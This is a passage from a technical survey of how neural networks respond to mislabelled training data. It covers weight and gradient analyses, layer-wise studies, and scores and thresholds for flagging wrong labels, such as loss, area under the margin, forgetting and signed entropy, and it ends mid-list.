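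Step 3 is false in general. The proof shows that adding a member to a set shortens the average distance, but it doesn't cover two sets where neither contains the other. For example, across the whole numbers from 0 to 10, the average distance to the nearest member of {0, 1, 2} is 3.27, while the average distance to {5} is 2.73. The smaller set is closer on average because 5 is in the middle.

For step 4, the team checked that each run's final weights were closer to its own starting weights than to those of other runs. This is a weak test because random starting points in a high-dimensional space are far apart, so any run that moves the weights by much less than the distance between starting points will pass. The test would also miss a closer solution that none of the 1,000 runs reached.

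Yang and colleagues also tested the claim by training seven networks with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of "labels", using the same number of updates each time. The distance rose with the percentage in every network. The experiment's name suggests that they removed labels from some examples, but they explain that they varied how many "kinds of samples" the network saw. The percentages therefore seem to refer to classes, so that 20% of CIFAR-10 would mean two of its ten classes. If so, the experiment shows that weights move farther when a task has more classes, and it didn't test partially labelled data or label noise, because every example had a correct label.

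The distances also differ enormously between architectures:

| Network | Training data | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | Flower photographs | 0.556 |
| Small TensorFlow network | MNIST | 1.358 |
| Small TensorFlow convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 4.026 |
| AlexNet | Flower photographs | 4.849 |
| YOLO v3 (an object detector) | Pascal VOC photographs | 26.863 |
| GoogLeNet | Flower photographs | 28.084 |
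| ResNet | Flower photographs | 8,785.243 |

The ResNet moved almost 16,000 times as far as the VGG network on the same photographs, so distance can't be a direct measure of how much each network learned. Yang and colleagues had expected the distance to increase with the complexity of the task and network, but it didn't. They suggest that different training settings affected the results, and that larger networks need smaller changes to store the same information.

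A more basic problem is that networks with different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, so that it outputs abx for a positive input x. If both weights start at 1, training could change the output to 4x by moving them to 2 and 2, a distance of 1.41, or to 4 and 1, a distance of 3. Batch normalisation allows even more rescaling of the weights. The distance also depends on the number of weights, since N weights that each move by δ cover a total distance of δ√N.

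Distance is more useful for comparing runs of the same network. It varied by only 1.3% to 2.3% across repeated runs of the two small TensorFlow networks, GoogLeNet and VGG, but by 12% to 23% for AlexNet, ResNet and YOLO. The runs being compared also need the same starting weights and settings, and a noisier dataset can give a shorter or longer distance depending on when training stops.

### Which parts of a weight matrix hold the errors

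The singular values of a weight matrix measure the strengths of its components. If the matrix is large and its entries are random, random matrix theory predicts that these values fill a band with a sharp upper edge, described by the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Weights start out random, so any component outside the band must come from training.

*Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022) compares random weights with those of networks trained on CIFAR-10, with either clean or partly shuffled labels. With clean labels, only the strongest 14% of components in the first hidden layer had directions that clearly differed from random ones after training. Shuffling 40% of the labels barely changed this result.

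Staats and colleagues set the components to zero one by one, starting with the weakest, and measured accuracy. With correct labels, they could remove about 90% of the components in one convolutional layer before training accuracy fell. With entirely random labels, accuracy dropped sharply after they had removed 30%. Accuracy on test images depended only on the strongest components. They concluded that the strongest components hold the general rule, the intermediate ones hold the wrong labels, and the weakest hold nothing useful.

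This suggests that deleting the weak and intermediate components could clean up a trained network. In networks trained with 40% noise, doing so raised test accuracy by up to 2.5 points. Staats and colleagues then also corrected the strong components, which the random part of a matrix inflates. In units where the random band of a large square matrix ends at 2, a component with a true strength of 2 appears as 2.5, and one with a true strength of 10 appears as 10.1. Shrinking the strong components to their estimated true strength and deleting the others raised accuracy by up to 6 points at high noise rates and by about 1 point at 20% noise.

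Staats and colleagues used 2,000 images with clean labels to decide how many components to delete, and many users have no such images. Deleting components also gave no improvement in networks trained far beyond the point of fitting every label, and the researchers think that the rule and the errors had become mixed together in the same components. Filtering a pretrained VGG network for ImageNet did not improve its test accuracy either.

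Si, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?*, studied the output layer of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. Unlike in the other experiments, each image has a set of candidate labels, and every class has a probability p of being flipped in or out of the set. At p = 0.1, an image has about ten wrong candidates on average, and the true class is missing from one set in ten. Since p is not a noise rate, results at p = 0.1 can't be compared with results at 10% symmetric noise.

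Si and colleagues compared the main directions of the weight matrix after training with and without errors, using a score that is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. Up to an error level of p = 0.1, the main directions were nearly identical and accuracy was nearly unchanged. With more errors, the directions diverged, the largest singular values fell quickly and the smallest approached zero.

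Their explanation uses a simpler model, a linear classifier trained on squared error with a penalty on large weights. Let X be the matrix of inputs, G the true labels, M the changes that the errors make to them, and λ the strength of the penalty. The weights are then

$$W'=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}(G+M),$$

which is the clean solution plus a separate term due to M. A standard theorem limits how far this extra term can rotate the main directions. The limit on the sine of the angle is proportional to √p and inversely proportional to the gap between the strong components and the rest, so directions that stand out clearly are hard to disturb.

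The argument explains why a few errors do little harm, but not where the damage starts. The limit rises smoothly with p, so it does not predict a change after p = 0.1. It also allows for the worst case, in which all the errors push the same way, whereas random errors mostly cancel. The features in the model are fixed, while the ResNet-34 learned its own.

Both studies find that the main directions of a weight matrix survive moderate label errors, but they differ on the weaker components. Si and colleagues keep the strongest components unchanged and refit the strengths of the others to the training data, because they think errors can suppress useful components as well as add useless ones.

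### The effective rank of the gradients

A network's weights reflect all of its training so far, while the gradient of a single example shows how that example would change the weights at one moment. *Fisher Rank Inflation* tracks how many different directions these per-example gradients point in as a network memorises wrong labels.

The study uses only the gradient for the output layer. For example i, this is every entry of the gradient at the logits, p<sub>i</sub> − ỹ<sub>i</sub>, multiplied by every entry of the features that feed into the layer. Two examples push the weights in similar directions if they have similar features and similar prediction errors. The calculation then goes as follows:

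1. Subtract the average gradient from each example's gradient.
2. Find the directions along which the gradients vary, and the amount of variation along each one. These amounts are the eigenvalues of the gradients' scatter matrix.
3. Divide each amount by the total, giving shares q<sub>1</sub>, q<sub>2</sub> and so on, which add up to 1.
4. Compute the effective rank:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k\Big).$$

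Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38, and three with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 2.23. Doubling every gradient doesn't change the effective rank, because the shares stay the same.

The effective rank rises when variation grows along a weak direction, meaning one whose share of the variation is below 1 divided by the current effective rank. For example, if two directions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, strengthening the weaker one until the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 raises the effective rank from 1.38 to 1.65. Wrong labels tend to raise the effective rank in this way. Correctly labelled cats push the weights in similar ways, but cats mislabelled as "dog", "ship" or "frog" push them differently depending on the label, and the pushes also vary with the features of each image.

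In the main experiments, the researchers trained networks on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with 50% symmetric noise and computed the effective rank on 4,096 of them during training. The effective rank rose as the networks began to fit the wrong labels, peaked, and then fell after they had fitted them. The peak came at epoch 52 on average for a ResNet18 and at epoch 101 for a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

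More wrong labels produced a higher peak in the ResNet18:

| Noise rate | Peak effective rank (average of three runs) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28.88 |
| 20% | 62.69 |
| 30% | 70.37 |
| 40% | 78.98 |
| 50% | 87.90 |
| 60% | 97.09 |

The first 20 percentage points of label noise more than doubled the peak in effective rank, and each further 10 points raised it by eight or nine. Even the clean run had a peak, so a rise in effective rank does not by itself mean the labels contain errors.

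The paper's theory explains why wrong labels increase the effective rank at a given moment, but not its rise and fall over a whole run. The fall must come from the remaining variation becoming concentrated in fewer directions. Gradients shrinking as the network fits its labels can't alone explain it, since the effective rank doesn't depend on their overall size.

### Which examples raise the rank

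To find the examples responsible, the researchers removed each of 2,048 training images in turn at the peak and measured how much the effective rank fell, which is that image's contribution. The table compares the number of wrong labels among the 100 images with the largest contributions with the share of wrong labels among all the images tested. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a larger contribution than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 would be guessing.

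| Data and network | Wrong labels overall | Wrong labels in top 100 | Probability of correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | about 50% | 96.2% | 0.683 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | about 50% | 95.0% | 0.681 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | about 50% | 69.2% | 0.601 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | about 50% | 92.2% | 0.806 |
| CIFAR-10 with human errors, ResNet18 | 39.7% | 94.4% | 0.608 |

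The top 100 therefore has a much higher share of wrong labels than chance would give, except with the vision transformer, where the improvement is modest. But about 1,000 of the 2,048 images had wrong labels at 50% noise, so even a perfect top 100 would contain only a tenth of the mislabeled images. The ranking is much weaker over the whole set, and the researchers say simpler scores based on loss or confidence sometimes do better.

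To check whether these contributions just pick out difficult images, the researchers compared three groups at the peak: correctly labelled images with ordinary losses, correctly labelled images with the highest losses, and wrongly labelled images that the network had already memorised. The average contribution was 0.0046 for the first group, slightly negative for the second and 0.0751 for the third. The difficult images did not raise the effective rank, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. But high loss is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because the network may already have fitted some rare or ambiguous images by then.

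In theory, wrong labels can raise the effective rank by adding directions that the correct examples don't use, or by strengthening weak directions that those examples already use. New directions accounted for 0% of the wrong examples' variation in the small convolutional network, 8% in the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and 59% in the ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, so the cause differs between cases. In the vision transformer, wrong labels contributed more even though the network did not meet the condition under which the theory guarantees this, so the theory is incomplete for that architecture.

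### Early and late layers

The output layer is only the last step of a deep network. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, measured how wrong labels affect each part. For layer l, they computed the average gradient on the same images twice, once with the clean labels and once with the noisy ones, and took the relative difference:

$$G^{(l)}=\frac{\lVert g_l^{\text{noisy}}-g_l^{\text{clean}}\rVert}{\lVert g_l^{\text{clean}}\rVert+\varepsilon},$$

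where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They also computed the average features of each class in each layer, once using the true labels and once using the given ones. For every mislabelled image, they checked whether its features were closer to the average for its given class than to the average for its true class. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise gave these results:

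| Measure | First block of layers | Last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in gradient, 20% noise | 1.57 | 1.83 |
| Change in gradient, 80% noise | 2.05 | 3.83 |
| Mislabelled images closer to their wrong class, 50% noise | 29.0% | 99.7% |

Wrong labels changed the gradients throughout the network, but when noise was heavy they changed those in the last block far more. By then, nearly all the mislabelled images had features resembling those of the wrong class. Fan and Li also trained a new linear classifier on each block's features to see how useful those features still were. The classifiers' average accuracy over the four blocks fell from 72.4% at 20% noise to 60.0% at 80% noise.

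The pattern was similar in a DenseNet-121 and a Wide ResNet, but Fan and Li report exceptions. In MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, only 20.9% of mislabelled images ended up closer to their wrong class in the last block. In a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50, the gradient difference between the first and last blocks was clear at 50% symmetric noise. With human labelling errors at a rate of about 9%, it almost vanished in the ResNet-34 and slightly reversed in the ResNet-50. The noise rate and the type of error both changed, so it is unclear which one mattered. Fan and Li say their results don't establish a universal law about depth.

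### Whether memorisation has a location

The measurements don't show that late layers store the wrong labels. Once a network has memorised that a photograph of a cat is a "dog", its last layers must represent it as a dog, because the prediction is computed from them. This would be true even if the weights responsible were in the first layer.

Changing the weights is a more direct test. According to *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), a 2021 study of image classifiers found that memorisation appeared abruptly in late layers and late epochs, and that resetting the final layers to an earlier checkpoint reversed it. This shows that memorisation depends on the final layers, but earlier layers may also play a part, because resetting any necessary step of a calculation can change its result.

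In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), researchers searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would change the prediction for a given training example. Removing fewer than ten neurons was enough for more than 90% of memorised examples, while more had to be removed for correctly labelled examples. These neurons were scattered over many layers, and their distribution across layers was similar for correct and wrong labels.

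Removing the neurons behind a wrong label also reduced the network's overall accuracy less than removing those behind a correct one, as expected if the wrong label's neurons mostly affect a single unusual example. Different wrong labels can depend on different neurons, so the total number involved may be large even if each label depends on only a few.

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, followed each layer through 4,000 epochs and measured how similar its features were at different times. They looked for three phases: learning general patterns, memorising atypical or mislabelled examples, and continuing to change after fitting everything. In a vision transformer, most layers moved from one phase to the next together. In a ResNet-18 trained without deliberately added label errors, the changes in the first layer and the last block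 matched the phases, but those in some layers between them did not. The phases were also easier to see with stochastic gradient descent than with Adam. Sharon and Dar marked the start of the memorisation phase by hand, so its timing is approximate, but their results do not fit the idea that only late layers change.

Studies also disagree about how much wrong labels damage the layers before the output. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* compared networks trained on clean and noisy labels by checking whether images that were close neighbours in one network's features were also close in the other's. By this test, the last hidden layers of very wide networks became almost equivalent at moderate noise rates. Wrong labels mostly affected the final step from features to raw output scores, which still differed between the networks and differed more as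 the noise rate rose.

This seems to contradict Fan and Li, who found that 99.7% of mislabelled training images had moved to the wrong class before the output layer. But the neighbour comparison used 2,000 test images, and a network could move the training images it has memorised while leaving the features of most other images nearly intact. This can only be part of the explanation, since Fan and Li's linear classifiers also lost accuracy on test images. Width may explain some of the remaining difference, because the hidden layers became equivalent only in networks with far more weights than training examples.

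Hidden layers do become less useful when the labels have no pattern to learn. The same study trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST with random labels, then froze the hidden layer and trained a new classifier on top of it with the true labels. This classifier was less accurate than one trained on a hidden layer of random, untrained weights. The gap was smaller in networks with more weights per training example, but it did not disappear.

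## Signals that mark individual wrong labels

A suspicion score ranks training examples by how likely their labels are to be wrong, so that someone checking a large dataset can start with the most doubtful ones. Most of the scores in this section need only the given labels and a record of the training run.

Anyone designing a score has to decide what to measure at each epoch, how to combine the measurements over time, and whether the network should train on the examples it scores. Most methods use the in-sample records described in the background section, even though the network may memorise a wrong label.

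### A worked example

Suppose a network is learning to tell cats from dogs. After each of four epochs, an experimenter records the probability the network assigns to the given label of each of three photographs: an easy one with the correct label, a hard clean example (a correctly labelled photograph that the network learns late), and one with a wrong label.

| Photograph | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Last-epoch loss | Mean loss | Mean probability | Standard deviation |
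|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Hard clean | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Wrong label | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.48 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

By epoch 4 the network has memorised the wrong label and gives it a lower loss than the hard clean photograph. Checking only the last epoch would therefore make the correct label look more doubtful. The averages rank the wrong label as the most doubtful because they include the three epochs in which the network preferred the other class.

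### Loss and probability of the given label

Let p<sub>i</sub><sup>(t)</sup> be the probability that the network gives to the given label of example i after epoch t. Over T epochs, the last-epoch loss and the mean loss are

$$-\ln p_i^{(T)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_i^{(t)}.$$

A high loss is evidence that a label is wrong because networks usually learn the patterns shared by many examples first, and a wrong label contradicts those patterns. *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of low loss as a sign of a correct label to early methods such as Co-teaching (Bo Han and colleagues, 2018). O2U-Net (2019) makes the network alternate between overfitting and underfitting, and flags examples whose loss stays high across epochs.

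The mean probability of the given label is a similar signal without the logarithm, but it can rank labels differently from the mean loss. If the network gives a label a probability of 0.001 in one epoch and 0.9 in three others, the mean loss is 1.81 and the mean probability is 0.68. A label that stays at 0.35 throughout has a lower mean loss, 1.05, but also a lower mean probability. The loss has no upper limit, so one epoch with a very low probability can dominate its average.

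Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, combined the mean probability with its standard deviation, which they call variability:

$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_i^{(t)},\qquad \hat\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_i^{(t)}-\hat\mu_i\right)^2}.$$

They used the language model RoBERTa to map four English text datasets by these two numbers. Most examples had a high mean and low variability, and the model learned them easily. A second group had high variability. A third, smaller group had a low mean and low variability, and the researchers suspected that many of its labels were wrong.

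To test this, they flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 fill-in-the-blank questions about everyday situations, and trained again. In a balanced test, a simple classifier that used only the mean probability separated flipped from unflipped examples with an F1 score of 100%, and one that used only variability scored 70%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that the method flags). The test was fairly easy because the researchers flipped only the labels of examples that the model had learned easily.

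The same classifier then flagged 31 of the original WinoGrande labels, and about 15,000 of the 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled samples of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. The mean probability was also lower where human annotators disagreed, so a low value can indicate a question without a clear answer as well as a mistake.

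Variability is a poor signal by itself because it can be high or low for wrong labels. If the network never fits a wrong label, the probability it gives that label stays near zero, so variability is low. The network memorised the wrong label in the worked example, which has the highest variability of the three. Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Training Dynamics*, also found a higher variance for mislabelled images, especially in the second half of training.

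Averaging over too long a run also weakens the signal. Suppose a network gives a wrong label a probability near 0 for 20 epochs and near 1 afterward, while the correct label of a hard example makes the same jump after 10 epochs. Over the first 20 epochs, the mean probabilities are about 0 and 0.5. Over 200 epochs they are about 0.90 and 0.95, and ordinary variation between examples could hide the difference.

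### Area under the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, averaged the logit margin instead. If z<sub>k</sub><sup>(t)</sup> is the logit for class k after epoch t, and ỹ is the given label, the area under the margin is

$$\text{AUM}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_{\tilde y}^{(t)}-\max_{k\neq\tilde y}z_k^{(t)}\right).$$

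A low average margin suggests that the label may be wrong. With two classes, the margin is ln(p/(1 − p)), so the three photographs have average margins of 2.67, 0.09 and −0.76. Only the mislabeled photograph has a negative average.

For most of training, a bird labelled "dog" has a negative margin, because updates from correctly labelled birds outweigh its own. A rare breed of dog with a correct label may also start with a negative margin, but far fewer examples push the network away from its label.

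Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of one clean and one mislabelled image from CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise to show why a single epoch is unreliable. The two curves crossed several times, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs. They stop recording before the first cut in the learning rate because the network memorises more after it. Rankings from networks of different depths and designs had a correlation of 98%, so the score seems to depend mostly on the dataset.

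### Forgetting and learning time

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network loses an example that it had already learned. Checking every example after every update would be too expensive, so they checked each one only when it appeared in a mini-batch:

1. Set every example's count to zero.
2. When an example appears, check whether the network predicts its given label.
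3. If it did so the last time but does not now, add one to the count. This is a forgetting event.
4. After training, rank the examples by their counts, and treat any example that the network never learned as having an infinite count.

The network fits a wrong label as an exception, and later updates from similar images with correct labels can undo it. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the images forgotten most often were those with changed labels. The network forgot every one of them at least once or never learned it. It forgot the same images much less often when they had their original labels, so the wrong labels caused the difference. Chance explains little of this forgetting, because when the team replaced real updates with shuffled ones, examples were forgotten at most twice, and usually never.

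Many clean examples are forgettable too. In CIFAR-10 without added errors, only 31% of the images were learned and never forgotten in all five training runs, and the most often forgotten ones tended to have unusual features. The forgetting count is also informative only over a long training run. In the worked example, the probabilities only rise, so all three photographs have a count of zero.

An example's learning time is the epoch from which the network always predicts the given label. It is 1, 3 and 4 for the three photographs. Toneva's team recorded a looser version, the first time the network predicts the given label. A steadier alternative is the number of epochs in which the network predicts that label, which is 4, 2 and 1 for the same photographs.

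Maini, Garg and colleagues, in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found that a network may learn an example late because its label is wrong or because the example is difficult for other reasons. They trained one network on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs together, with 10% of the labels wrong. Many correctly labelled photographs took as long to learn as the mislabelled examples. In another test, each class had five subgroups of 32 to 500 images, and the network learned the smaller subgroups later although their labels were correct.

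Their solution was to see which examples the network forgets after it stops training on them:

1. Split the training data at random into halves A and B.
2. Train the network on A until it fits every label.
3. Continue training on B alone.
4. For each example in A, record the epoch after which the network never predicts its given label again.

If the network forgets an example's label early while training on half B, that suggests the label is wrong. Half B contains many correctly labelled examples that resemble a mislabelled one, and training on them makes the network quickly forget the wrong label. B contains few examples that resemble a rare one, so little contradicts what the network learned about it. Common but difficult examples resemble others in B that reinforce their labels. Maini and colleagues derived the same pattern for linear models with more weights than examples, although those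 models eventually forget the rare examples too.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise, second-split forgetting had an AUC of 0.94. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Scores based on the first half of the procedure had AUCs from 0.58 to 0.90. The method also worked when the language model BERT was trained on film reviews. All ten sentences that the researchers list as forgotten by the third epoch had wrong labels, such as "Lacks depth" labelled as positive. Scoring the examples in B as well takes a second round of training with the halves swapped.

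### Gradient scores

A wrong label that the network has not fitted produces a large gradient. The measure of its size that takes the least compute is ‖p − ỹ‖, the length of the gradient at the logits, where p is the predicted probabilities and ỹ is the given label. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite introduced this score in 2021 as EL2N.

With two classes, the length of the error vector is √2 times one minus the given label's probability, so averaging it ranks examples the same way as the mean probability. With more classes, the length also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. If the given label has probability 0.2 and one other class has 0.8, the length is 1.13. If eight other classes share the 0.8 equally, it is 0.85. For the same probability on the given label, EL2N is therefore higher when the network puts most of the rest on one other class, as it often does for a wrong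 label, than when it spreads the rest across many classes.

GraNd, from the same work, is the length of the loss gradient with respect to all the weights. For the output layer alone, this is ‖p − ỹ‖ times the length of the feature vector that feeds the layer. VoG (variance of gradients) measures how much the gradient of the given label's logit with respect to the input pixels varies between checkpoints. The contributions to effective rank described earlier are also a gradient-based score.

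Influence functions use gradients from the finished network instead of the trajectory. They estimate how the loss on test image k would change if training example j counted slightly more:

$$I(j,k)=-\nabla L_k^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L_j.$$

Here ∇L<sub>j</sub> and ∇L<sub>k</sub> are the gradients of the loss on the two examples, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The product −H<sup>−1</sup>∇L<sub>j</sub> estimates how the weights would move, and multiplying it by ∇L<sub>k</sub> gives the effect on the test image's loss. A positive value means the training example raises the test loss. Koh and Liang brought this method from classical statistics to deep learning in 2017.

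The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so it is too large to compute for most networks. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, used only its diagonal for a small network that separated handwritten 4s from 9s. They relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s and averaged each training image's influence over all the misclassified test images. At one threshold, they flagged almost 90% of the changed labels (about 1,070) and 0.4% of the others (about 40).

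This set-up favoured the method. All the wrong labels were 9s labelled as 4s, so most of the test mistakes were probably 9s read as 4s, and tracing these mistakes leads directly to the mislabelled 9s. Unlike the scores above, the method also needs test images with reliable labels. On chest X-rays, Jørgensen and colleagues computed the Hessian for the last layer only, and the mislabelled images again tended to have higher influence.

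### Why entropy needs the given label

Entropy measures how unsure a prediction is. For predicted probabilities p<sub>k</sub> it is

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all the classes are equal. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, tracked it on medical images. The entropy of correctly labelled images fell steadily, while that of mislabelled ones stayed high.

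However, the entropy formula does not contain the given label. If a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", the entropy is 0.67 whichever label the photograph has. High entropy shows only that the prediction is uncertain, as it also is for hard clean examples. Summed over the four epochs of the worked example, entropy is 1.19 for the easy photograph, 2.27 for the hard clean one and 1.59 for the one with the wrong label, so entropy alone would flag the hard clean photograph first.

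Li and colleagues add the missing information as a sign. In each epoch, the entropy counts as positive if the network's top prediction matches the given label and as negative if it does not. The score, called the signed entropy integral, is the sum over all epochs:

$$\text{SEI}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}s^{(t)}H\!\left(p^{(t)}\right),\qquad s^{(t)}=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the top prediction is the given label,}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

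It is 1.19, −0.08 and −0.94 for the three photographs. The hard clean photograph's early negative values and later positive values nearly cancel, while the mislabeled photograph's values are negative until the last epoch.

Li and colleagues tested each part of the score on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, after changing 20% of the labels to classes that a network tends to confuse with the true one. The full score had an F1 of 59.4%, compared with 45.1% without the sign and 44.6% with the sign but only the final epoch. The network was CLIP, which compares an image with a text description of each class, but the score also worked with ordinary image classifiers.

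The score gives little weight to confident disagreement. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 in every epoch, a wrong label adds only −0.06 to the score per epoch. A clean photograph that the network narrowly misclassifies for a few epochs can then look more suspicious than the mislabelled one. The margin avoids this problem because the same wrong label has a margin of −4.6 in every epoch. Mislabelled images in Li's data mostly kept a high entropy, so confident disagreement may have been rare there.

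Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, combine entropy with the loss. Each example has a trust value α, which starts at 1. The network trains towards a mixture of the given label, with weight α, and its own prediction, with weight 1 − α. Gradient descent adjusts α along with the weights, and the gradient for α is

$$-\ln p_{\tilde y}-H(p),$$

the loss on the given label minus the entropy. Trust falls when this is positive. Early in training a network with ten classes may give each one a probability of 0.1. The loss and the entropy are then both 2.30 and trust does not change, although the loss alone would look alarming. In the worked example, the gradients add up to −0.53, 0.93 and 4.33, so the wrong label loses far more trust than the hard clean photograph.

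Moturu and colleagues state that trust rises whenever the network agrees with the given label and falls whenever it disagrees. The first claim is always true, but the second fails with three or more classes if the network ranks the given label a close second. For example, if the network assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 and the given label is the second class, the loss (0.80) is lower than the entropy (0.86), so trust rises. Labels that confuse two similar classes are the most likely to cause this.

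### Setting a threshold without clean labels

A ranking does not show how many examples to flag. Someone who knows the noise rate can flag that share of the examples, starting with the most suspicious. They can estimate the rate by relabelling a random sample by hand. If 80 of 400 sampled labels are wrong, the noise rate is about 20%, give or take 4 points. Wang and colleagues point out that methods based on small losses usually need either this rate or a preset threshold.

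A mixture model estimates the threshold from the scores themselves. It assumes that the losses of correct and wrong labels form two overlapping humps. Arazo and colleagues fitted two beta distributions in 2019, and DivideMix (2020) used two Gaussians. An algorithm called expectation–maximisation finds the humps:

1. Guess the centre, width and share of each hump.
2. For each example, compute the probability that its loss came from the high-loss hump.
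3. Recompute each hump's centre, width and share, weighting the examples by these probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Suppose the losses form a low-loss hump with 80% of the examples, a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and a high-loss hump with the other 20%, a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. An example with a loss of 1.0 then has a 20% chance of belonging to the high-loss hump, and one with a loss of 1.2 has a 69% chance. The threshold falls between these two losses.

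The beta mixture always splits the examples into two groups, even when few labels are wrong, and the second group may then consist mostly of hard examples with correct labels. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set, where most labels are correct, Pleiss and colleagues found that the beta mixture flagged 15.5% of the images, compared with 3.0% for their own method. Moturu and colleagues found that using two components led them to change many correct labels, so they fit three Gaussians to the trust values and change only the labels in the lowest group. They treat the middle group as ambiguous and leave its labels unchanged.

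Another approach is to plant errors and see what scores they get. Pleiss and colleagues add a fake class and move a random set of training images into it. To make the fake class as large as the others, they move N/(c + 1) images, where N is the number of images and c the number of real classes. For 45,000 images in ten classes, that is about 4,100. Every label in the fake class is wrong, and the network can fit these labels only by memorising them. Any other image counts as mislabelled if its area under the margin is no higher than the 99th percentile of the fake class. The moved images have lost their given labels, so they have to be scored in a second run that moves a different set. Li and colleagues use the same fake class but take its average score as the threshold.

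The planted labels have to behave like the real errors, and under pair-flip noise they don't. Suppose the network's probabilities match the label frequencies in a ten-class dataset. With 20% uniform noise, a wrongly labelled image has a margin of about −3.6 and a planted one about −2.1, so most real errors fall below the threshold. With 40% pair-flip noise, the real errors have a margin of about −0.4 and the planted ones about −1.8, so the threshold misses many real errors. Pleiss and colleagues found that the method still worked well at 20% pair-flip noise, but recall dropped at 30% and 40%.

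The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection*, applied both a two-Gaussian mixture and the fake-class method to margins accumulated over training. They used CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong in a way that depended on the image:

| Network | F1 with mixture | F1 with fake class |
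|---|---|---|
| CLIP features with a small classifier | 22.4% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-34 trained from scratch | 88.5% | 57.7% |

The mixture's result with CLIP had a standard deviation of 33.5 points over ten runs, so it probably failed completely in some of them. The fake-class result for the ResNet-34 is close to the 57.1% that flagging every image would give. At a noise rate of 9%, flagging every image gives 16.5%, and Kim and colleagues report 16.7%. The threshold was apparently so high that it flagged nearly the whole dataset, so these results are weak evidence of how well the margin ranks images.

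ChronoSelect, by Wang and colleagues, uses fixed rules to sort training images into three groups. It keeps four running averages of the predictions for each image, from long-term to recent, under both weak and strong image distortions. If the loss of the given label falls from each average to the next under both distortions, and the top predictions agree, the image counts as clean. If the loss falls but the predictions sometimes disagree, the image counts as a boundary case. All other images count as noisy, and the network stops using their labels. Loss also falls steadily when a network memorises a wrong label, so the rule depends on catching wrong labels before the network begins to fit them.

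### Detectors learned from trajectories

Averages discard the order of events. The probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 have the same mean as 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, but in the second case the network first accepted the label and then rejected it. Jia and colleagues therefore trained a second network to read the whole curve:

1. Take a dataset with almost no errors and change some of its labels, keeping a list of which ones.
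2. Train an image classifier on it and record the probability of each given label at every epoch.
3. Train a detector to predict from each curve whether the label is on the list.
4. Train a classifier on the dataset to be checked, and pass its curves to the detector.

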